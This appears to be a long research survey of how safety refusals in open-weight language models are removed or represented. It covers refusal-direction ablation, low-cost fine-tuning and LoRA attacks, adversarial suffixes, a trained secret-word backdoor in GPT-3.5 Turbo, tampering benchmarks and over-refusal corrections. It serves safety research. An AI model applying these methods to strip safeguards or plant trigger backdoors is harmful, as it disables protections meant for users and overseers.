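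In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a probe to tell refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones. The probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, before the model had done much computation, so they suspected that it was picking up differences in wording between the two sets of prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening.

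Either intervention alone would be weak evidence. Refusals could fall after ablation because the model is so damaged that it produces gibberish. Adding a large vector could push the activations into a region that never occurred in training, where a cautious model might default to an apology. Neither explanation accounts for both results. If removing $r$ simply broke the model, that would not explain why adding $r$ makes it fluently refuse requests it would otherwise answer, with invented justifications.

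In the final paper, the researchers kept only candidate vectors that could also induce refusal on their selection set. This partly guaranteed success in the addition test, although that test used new requests. In the earlier forum post, they had selected the direction only for its ability to remove refusals, and it induced them as well, so the forum post's experiment is the better test of the second prediction.

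Another test checked whether the edit merely blocked certain phrases. When a user asked the edited Llama-3 8B to write the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", it did. On a random sample of harmless tasks, its answers were nearly indistinguishable from the original model's and often identical. However, its description of itself did not match its new behaviour. Given a list of requests and asked which it should refuse, the edited model still rejected a question about Molotov cocktails, oddly explaining that the question was factual and did not call for a creative response.

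Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, says more cautiously that ablation suggests a feature is necessary for the kind of inputs tested, and that steering suggests it is sufficient in a particular context. The qualification matters here because some of the edited models resumed refusing when the context changed.

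### The effect of the system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt was long and included an instruction not to give harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only described the model as a helpful assistant. HarmBench's rules require testers to use each model's default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues did this, then repeated the tests without system prompts. The table gives the share of 159 harmful requests for which HarmBench's classifier judged that the model had produced the harmful content.

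| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models, but the edited Llama-2 models gave far fewer harmful answers with it. To test whether the wording caused this difference, the researchers gave Llama-2's safety instructions to Qwen. The rate of harmful answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2 appears to follow system prompts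 more closely in general, but the cause is unknown.

Someone who has downloaded a model can delete its system prompt, so the last column better indicates what they could get from it. The column before it is at least as relevant to the mechanism of refusal. It shows that an explicit instruction to avoid harm still prevented most harmful answers from the edited Llama-2 models, even though they could no longer write along the refusal direction. A model may be able to follow an instruction to decline without using this direction, but the experiment didn't test that. The results do show that the direction is necessary for refusal in Llama-2 only when nobody has told the model to refuse.

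### Effects on knowledge and truthfulness

The researchers gave all 13 models standard tests before and after weight orthogonalisation to check whether the edit had stopped refusals by damaging the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.2. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8. Most changes on the other general tests were also too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen 7B was the main exception, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

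TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell for all 13 models after the edit, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions. Many concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often requires rejecting the premise, which seems to have something in common with refusing a request. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B's answer was that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. The edited version's answer acknowledged that there was "no definitive proof" but also gave possible reasons for governments to hide the truth, such as fear of public panic.

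Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported the reverse in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. When they added a refusal vector to Llama-2 7B as part of a combined intervention, its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6. They did not interpret this as a gain in honesty, because the model had become more inclined to decline questions, which the test rewards. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues measured may likewise reflect a loss of caution rather than knowledge, though the UFO answer was worse by any standard.

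Ablation also did less damage than subtracting $d$ only at the layer it came from, though the two stopped refusals about equally well. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage by loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on answers that each original model had written to harmless instructions. For Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction had a higher loss than ablation in all 13 models, probably because it shifts every request by the same amount. In the toy case, it moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), while ablation moves it only to (0.16, −0.12).

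### What the direction might represent

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They showed that each of 13 models contains at least one direction with these effects, but not that it is the only one, that their method finds the cleanest version of it, or that larger or closed models have one. They also say that its meaning is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it, but the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept we have a name for.

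Two of their smaller experiments support different interpretations of the refusal direction. In one, they took the direction from each of four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base model. Much as in the chat models, the base models' activations aligned with it on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Base models don't refuse, so the direction is unlikely to mean "I should refuse this" in them and more likely means something like "this is harmful". The researchers concluded that safety training probably reuses an existing direction.

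The other experiment tested an adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish that stops a model from refusing a harmful request when appended to it. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produced a strong signal along the refusal direction. The signal stayed strong when the researchers appended random text of the same length, but fell to about the level of harmless requests when they appended the adversarial suffix. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The signal therefore fell along with the model's refusals, even though the requests were as harmful as before. Researchers who had studied a harmfulness direction in another model reported that suffixes barely affected it, which would mean the two directions are different. However, the experiment on the refusal direction used only one small model and one suffix.

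*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses steering towards refusal as an example of an experiment that finds a way to control a behaviour but does not establish that the model itself represents the concept and computes with it. That takes further evidence, such as showing that the vector has the same effect on very different inputs or that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Some later work also questions whether a single direction controls refusal. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

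### Removing false refusals and keeping the rest

Ablating the direction found by Arditi and colleagues removes both justified and unjustified refusals. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They computed the usual difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, which they call the true refusal vector. They then computed a false refusal vector the same way, but replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that the model tended to refuse, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

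Ablating the unmodified false refusal vector in Llama-2 7B raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 14.8% to 100%. But it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, because the false refusal vector overlapped with the true refusal vector and ablating it removed part of that vector too.

Their solution was to clean the false refusal vector $w$ with the ablation formula itself, subtracting its component along the true refusal vector $r$ (here scaled to a length of one):

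$$w' = w - r\,(r \cdot w).$$

In the toy case, let $w$ be (2, 1). Then $w'$ is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $r$. Ablating $w'$ from the harmful average (4, 5) moves the average slightly, to (3.84, 5.12), but its projection onto $r$ stays at 6.4, so the signal that triggers a justified refusal is intact.

With the cleaned vector ablated, Llama-2 7B complied with 65.6% of the harmless prompts and only 3.1% of the harmful ones. Before the edit, the model refused to explain how to kill the lights in a bedroom, on the grounds that it would not encourage violent activities. Afterwards it told the user to find the switch, but it still refused to write a program for cracking passwords.

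The researchers repeated the test on four other models, this time using JailbreakBench for the harmful requests and an automatic judge to score the answers.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after | Complied with harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5% → 5% | 60.9% → 74.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4% → 6% | 27.3% → 47.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 3% → 5% | 14.8% → 65.6% |
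| Llama-2 13B | 2% → 4% | 5.5% → 26.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 5% → 5% | 4.7% → 30.5% |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point in every model. Compliance rose less on harmless prompts from collections that had not supplied examples for the vector. Llama-2 7B's compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4% on a hard subset of XSTest and from 59% to 65% on OKTest, where compliance fell by a point in two of the other models. Three models each complied with two more of the 100 harmful requests than before and did slightly worse on a second harmful set. Increases this small could be chance in any one model, but a developer would want a much larger test before relying on the edit.

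Wang and colleagues could also subtract only part of the overlap, which makes the edit remove more refusals. When asked about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2 7B still refused with the overlap fully removed, calling the practice unsafe and unhygienic. With a little of the overlap left in, it answered but warned that removing the heads could harm the fishes' health. With more left in, it simply gave instructions. Leaving in more of the overlap also eventually led it to help with a browser extension that would charge shoppers different prices according to their ethnicity. Harmful compliance rose at different rates in different models. Llama-2 13B stayed safe the longest, apparently because its two vectors were initially further apart.

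This experiment raises doubt about whether all refusals depend on a single direction. The cleaned vector is orthogonal to the true refusal vector from the same point in the network, so removing it leaves the true refusal signal unchanged at that point. Removing it still eliminated about 60% of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Either some refusals depend on other directions, or the cleaned vector carries information that later layers would have converted into the main refusal signal. The compliance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

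Maskey and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one vector can correct false refusals in general. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Ablating the ordinary refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on false refusals. They also computed a false refusal direction for each task, and found that the directions for translation, sentiment analysis and code-breaking differed. A task-specific correction eliminated the false refusals in their tests and preserved more justified refusals than ablating the single direction did.

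## Comparisons with fine-tuning

Before refusal ablation existed, people made "uncensored" chat models by fine-tuning. Both methods sharply reduce refusals, but they differ in the data they need, whether they use gradients, how much of the weights they can change, what they teach the model, and how predictable the result is.

### Data and gradients

Fine-tuning needs requests paired with answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ to a model's weights $\theta$ that minimises

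$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's request and $a_i$ the answer the model should give. If the model gives the desired answer a probability of 1%, that example adds 4.6 to the sum, and at 50% it adds only 0.7. Training software follows the gradient to lower this sum. Nothing in the formula mentions refusal. Whether the model becomes more or less willing to help depends on the answers in the examples.

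Unlike fine-tuning, ablation needs only requests, not answers to them, and it replaces the gradient steps with two averages and a subtraction. *WRDO* (2026) describes it as a one-shot edit that adds no compute when the model runs.

Ablation doesn't necessarily need fewer examples than fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues undid most of one model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, whereas Arditi and colleagues used 256 requests to compute their directions. But ablation doesn't require answers, and a harmful request is much easier to write than a good answer to it. For their fine-tuning experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues had to assemble 51 harmful requests with high-quality compliant answers.

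The choice of harmless requests affects how well ablation works. According to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), researchers had picked these requests for convenience, and nobody had controlled how their topics compared with those of the harmful requests. Matching the topics left no working direction, so a more careful choice of comparison can produce a worse edit.

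### How much of a matrix can change

Many models with seven or eight billion weights contain 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Full fine-tuning can change each of the 16,777,216 entries in such a matrix independently.

A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix alone and trains a small addition to it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, give the formula. Where the model used to compute $h = Wx$, it now computes

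$$h = Wx + BAx,$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In an adapter of rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and $B$ has 4,096 rows of 16, which makes 131,072 numbers in total. Their product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it can alter the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions.

Weight orthogonalisation makes a rank-one edit. Its column and its row have 4,096 numbers each, so 8,192 numbers fix the whole change.

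| Method | Numbers that fix the change | Share of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Rank-16 adapter | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| Rank-one edit | 8,192 | 0.05% |

A rank-one edit can nevertheless move every entry. It changes the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by the $i$-th number of the column times the $j$-th number of the row, which is zero only if one of the two is zero. In the toy case from the previous section, the column is $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the row $r^{\top}W$ is (1.4, 0.6), so the edit subtracts

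$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.36 \\ 1.12 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

from $W$. All four entries change, but not independently, because the second row of the change is always 4/3 of the first. Full fine-tuning has no such constraint.

Refusal ablation has even fewer than 8,192 free parameters. The row $r^{\top}W$ is determined by $r$ and the existing weights, so only $r$ can be chosen, and every edited matrix uses the same $r$. If the model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the 4,096 entries of $r$ determine the edit to the entire model. The version in Young's 2025 comparison adds one more number, which scales the subtraction. An adapter, by contrast, has its own $A$ and $B$ for each matrix it modifies.

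*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that adapters weakened safety training more than full fine-tuning did in models that handle both images and text, even though adapters adjust fewer parameters. Given identical training data, the models trained with adapters consistently produced more unsafe answers than the fully fine-tuned ones and were about equally helpful. The data included some harmful examples, and once the researchers removed them, the two methods gave similar results. They suspect that adapters learn more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones.

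### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two of the leading chat models of the time, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained all of Llama's weights themselves, but used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo because its weights were private. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

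Training on ten openly harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With 50 such examples, the rate for Llama-2 reached 80.3%. Training on ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the models to put obedience first raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

The more surprising results came from ordinary training data not designed to weaken refusal. Dolly and Alpaca are collections of everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images.

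| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the increases: the models may have forgotten some of their safety training as they learned new material, or training them to be more helpful may have made them less cautious. After fine-tuning, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate, but not below 19.7%, more than three times its starting level.

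A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Refusal ablation is deliberate, since it requires computing a refusal direction and removing it from every matrix.

Lermen and colleagues deliberately weakened refusal in Llama 2-Chat 70B by training an adapter on artificial examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, using one GPU and less than $200. The original model refused 95% of the 783 requests in a test they wrote, while the fine-tuned model refused five, or 0.6%. The test also had 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training examples. With these included, the fine-tuned model still refused only 1.9%, so the effect of the training extended beyond the kinds of request in the examples. The model's MMLU score went from 62% to 63%.

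Eight months before Arditi and colleagues published their paper, Lermen and colleagues used a fine-tuned adapter to remove nearly all of a large model's refusals, with no measurable loss on the two general tests they ran. This result weakens any simple claim that fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities while ablation largely preserves them.

### Tests of several methods together

The Safety Gap Toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison. They applied both methods to Llama-3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the 51 harmful requests and answers and others on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, and applied refusal ablation to another version. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-405B but could not ablate it, because their ablation code did not support the compressed format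 needed to fit the model on their hardware.

They measured compliance, knowledge and answer quality separately. To measure compliance, they asked more than 1,100 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on related subjects, most of them harmless in themselves, and checked which option the model assigned the highest probability. This let them measure knowledge even in models that would refuse to answer. To measure answer quality, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

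Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions about biology, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Neither fine-tuning nor ablation changed the knowledge scores much. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals on the quality of their answers to trivia questions, though the gap narrowed in larger models. The ablated models scored about the same as the originals. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered quality too, so the harmful content of the 51 examples can't be the only cause.

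The comparison is somewhat biased towards ablation, because Dombrowski and colleagues accepted only refusal directions that left the model's responses to harmless prompts nearly unchanged, while the fine-tuning objective included no such condition. A fairer comparison would apply the same condition to both methods. The quality test was also small and relied on a single automatic judge. Still, a study that used only multiple-choice questions, as Lermen and colleagues did, would have missed this kind of damage.

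Two larger studies compare many ways of tampering with a model, but neither tests refusal ablation. The first, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tests 11 methods on variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine with different refusal training and 65 trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology. Five of the methods search for effective prompts. The other six change the model through full fine-tuning, adapters trained on targeted text, adapters trained on harmless text, pruning, and two kinds of disturbance to its activations.

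Tampering succeeded on all nine refusal-trained models. On the unlearning models, the better of full fine-tuning and adapter training did at least as well as the best prompt-based method in 64 of 65 cases. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text succeeded and failed on much the same models as the simpler prompt-based methods, while targeted fine-tuning had a different pattern of successes and failures. Of the methods in this study, pruning is the most similar to refusal ablation. Nobody has yet tested directly whether the two behave alike, but if they do, ablation may expose different weaknesses than targeted fine-tuning does, and a developer who tests only one of the two could miss some.

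In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against eight kinds of fine-tuning and one method that alters how the model represents the prompt. They mention abliteration as an accessible form of tampering but did not test it. For nearly every pairing of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. An automatic judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

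For every model, at least one method produced an average score above 0.74. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 across the models, and adapters averaged 0.81 despite having far fewer adjustable weights. Fine-tuning on harmless text again made the models more harmful, which suggests that Qi and colleagues' finding was not limited to 2023 models. In preliminary tests on two larger models, adapters scored 0.86 on the one with 32 billion weights and 0.93 on the one with 70 billion.

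The limit on lost ability was essential. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and selected the most harmful result, fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. The model still agreed to harmful requests, but it was probably too damaged to be much help with them. Smaller models refused about as rarely as larger ones, but their vaguer answers received lower harmfulness scores, which made them look more resistant to tampering.

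Calculating a difference in means gives the same result every time for the same model and requests. Fine-tuning starts an adapter from partly random numbers, and its outcome depends on settings that Hossain and colleagues had to search for. Qi and colleagues found that more aggressive training on the same harmless data usually reduced safety more. But ablation's effect still varies between models. Direction-based ablation left far more refusals in some newer models than in their predecessors, and many of the refusals it removed from Llama-2 models returned when those models had a system prompt.

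### Why so little undoes safety training

Fine-tuning on ten examples, or removing one direction, can undo safety training that took a large company months. Studies of how safety training changes a model's weights suggest that this is possible because the training makes only a small change and leaves the model's existing abilities in place.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. They found neurons in its feed-forward layers that made offensive words more likely. They used preference optimisation to train the model to favour inoffensive text, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts dropped from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the training had barely changed these neurons or any other part of the model. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset in the residual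 stream that made the neurons fire less strongly. When the researchers made seven of them easier to trigger, the score rose back to 0.458.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied behavior closer to refusal than toxic language in GPT-2 medium, which was not a chat model. It used an artificial language in which every input combined a task with something to perform it on. In English, for example, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb", while asking for the history of bombs is fine, so neither part alone determines whether a request is safe. The researchers trained small models on this language and then used three different methods to teach them to give an empty response to unsafe combinations.

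All three methods made small changes to the feed-forward weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and left safe inputs almost unaffected. The changes pushed unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the inputs that a matrix turns into zero, so little of their content got through. Inputs designed to imitate jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so they did not trigger this mechanism. Jain and colleagues also found that safety training separated safe from unsafe requests in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which makes it more likely that the findings from the artificial setting apply to real models.

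Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that safe behaviour depends on in Llama-2's 7B and 13B chat models. They scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusal. Setting fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

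When the researchers ignored the second score and removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing from each weight matrix only the one direction, out of 4,096, that mattered most for refusal cut accuracy to 38%. This was a rank-one edit, like refusal ablation, but its direction came from refusals alone, without harmless requests for comparison. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests is therefore probably much of the reason ablation spares a model's other abilities, which the small size of a rank-one edit doesn't explain.

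Lee and colleagues measured how far training moved each weight and found small changes across the whole model. Wei and colleagues found a sparse set of critical weights by testing what stops working when weights are removed. The findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Both suggest that the ability to produce unwanted text survives safety training, which would explain why the knowledge scores reported by Dombrowski and colleagues barely changed, whichever method they used.

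Fine-tuning and ablation may still remove refusal in different ways. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights most important for safety. If fine-tuning worked by damaging those weights, freezing them should have protected the model. After training on 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen, and 89% with the top two thirds of weights, ranked by importance for safety, frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten training examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Ablation cannot create a new pathway, because it only removes what the model writes along an existing direction.

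### Where the methods overlap

Some edits fall between ablation and fine-tuning. *WRDO* keeps a separate direction for each harmful prompt and optimises their weights in the final direction, instead of averaging them equally. Like the search for refusal cones, this adds a fitting step before the usual projection. Low-rank adapters can store both fine-tuning changes and the edits that Wei and colleagues made to remove safety-critical directions, so the file format doesn't distinguish the two methods either.

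The distinction still matters because sample answers can teach a model things that ablation can't. Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples taught the models to use a new name and to begin their answers with a stock phrase. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a few secret words followed them. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the words and 4.2% without them, so an ordinary safety test would have found little wrong. Ablating a refusal direction removes the same component from the model's activations on every request, and it doesn't train the model on examples from which it could learn a password.

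Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In experiments by Che and colleagues, one unlearning method reduced a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 24%, about chance level, and tampering raised it back to 71%. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 points. One step is unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Longer training on new material could add knowledge that the original model never had.

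This affects what researchers can learn about the original model from an edited one. If a fine-tuned model answers a dangerous question well, the answer may come partly from the training examples, which isn't possible with an ablated model because ablation involves no training examples. The difference may be small with only 51 examples, as the unchanged knowledge scores reported by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest, but it grows with the amount and quality of the training data.

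## Studies of how refusal is represented inside the model

What ablation removes from a model depends on how the model represents refusal. Some researchers find that one direction is enough to account for refusal, while others find many. They agree more about whether a model that no longer refuses can still recognise a harmful request.

### What each kind of experiment can show

| Experiment | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
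|---|---|---|
| Probe: a classifier reads a property from the activations | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering: researchers add a vector | The vector is enough to cause the behaviour | Whether the model normally causes it that way, and whether other vectors would do the same |
| Ablation: researchers remove a direction | The behaviour depended on that direction for the requests they tested | What the direction represents, and whether the behaviour also depends on others |

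If a model still refuses after researchers ablate a direction, the direction may be irrelevant to refusal, or another part of the model may be compensating for its removal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a study that found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until researchers suppress the features that normally contribute to refusal.

### Searching for more than one direction

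A difference in means yields one direction for each layer and token, so it can't reveal whether others would work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions instead. They started from a random vector $r$, left the model's weights alone, and used gradient descent to adjust $r$ until it lowered a sum of three errors:

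$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first error is low when ablating $r$ makes the model answer harmful requests. The second is low when adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless requests, and the third is low when ablating $r$ leaves its answers to harmless requests unchanged. The $\lambda$s weight the errors. The researchers generated the target answers for the search with the same model, by ablating or adding its difference in means.

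Ablating the new directions stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and did less damage to the model. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 when the difference in means was ablated, but only to 56.7 when the new direction was ablated.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone is the set of all sums that use no negative amounts of any of them:

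$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In a "concept cone" for refusal, every direction controls refusal, including those between the edges. In two dimensions, with $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The cone excludes negative amounts of either vector because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

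To test this, the researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. More of the sampled directions failed as the cones gained dimensions, and in the Qwen family this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide in the 14-billion-weight Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one.

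A cone could still reflect a single mechanism, if all its directions disrupt the same later step. The fact that its edges are perpendicular doesn't rule this out. When $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length one, removing $v$ leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - v\,(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x.$$

But this holds only at the point of the edit. A later layer might write along $r$ whenever the component along $v$ is large, in which case removing $v$ early would also weaken $r$ in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means weakened the difference in means in later layers, and vice versa. This may be why ablating the cleaned false refusal vector stopped so many refusals in Llama-2 7B.

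Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating either one leaves the other as strongly present as before at every layer $l$:

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $x_{-\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ is ablated. The cosine measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

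With this condition added to the search, they still found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each reduced refusals clearly more than a random direction did, though those found later worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell further with each of these directions added to the ablation, and ablating four together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

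A direction found by optimisation might lie in a region that no text reaches. To check, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes weakened it and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so the wording of a prompt can affect this direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when it refuses an ordinary request. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted every direction to the same sample answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

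Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks and analysed the resulting shifts in its activations as a set of perpendicular directions. One dominant direction governed refusal. Several smaller ones represented features such as hypothetical narrative and role-playing, and promoted or suppressed the dominant one. If other models also have several inputs feeding one main signal, that would explain why removing any of various directions can reduce refusals.

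*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) represents a view that keeps the single direction but adds an offset. An affine function is a straight-line relationship that need not pass through zero, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Instead of leaving every projection at zero, an affine edit removes the component along $r$ and then puts back the amount that harmless requests have on average:

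$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + r\,(r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

In the earlier toy example, plain ablation moved both averages to (0.16, −0.12). The affine edit adds back the harmless average's component along the direction, 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12). This moves the harmful average from (4, 5) to the harmless average, (1, 1), which stays where it was. The offset changes where the edit puts activations along a direction and is unrelated to how many directions there are.

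### Many directions with nearly the same effect

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared harmless requests with 11 kinds of prompt that models decline, rightly or wrongly. These included requests for hate speech and help with crime, but also questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of the resulting directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

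Adding any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers built a test set of 200 prompts on which each unedited model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Gemma refused at least 92% of both when any of the 11 directions was added. The answers differed mainly in style. The direction from questions about the model as a person produced refusals that stressed it wasn't human, and the one from incomplete questions produced terse statements of confusion.

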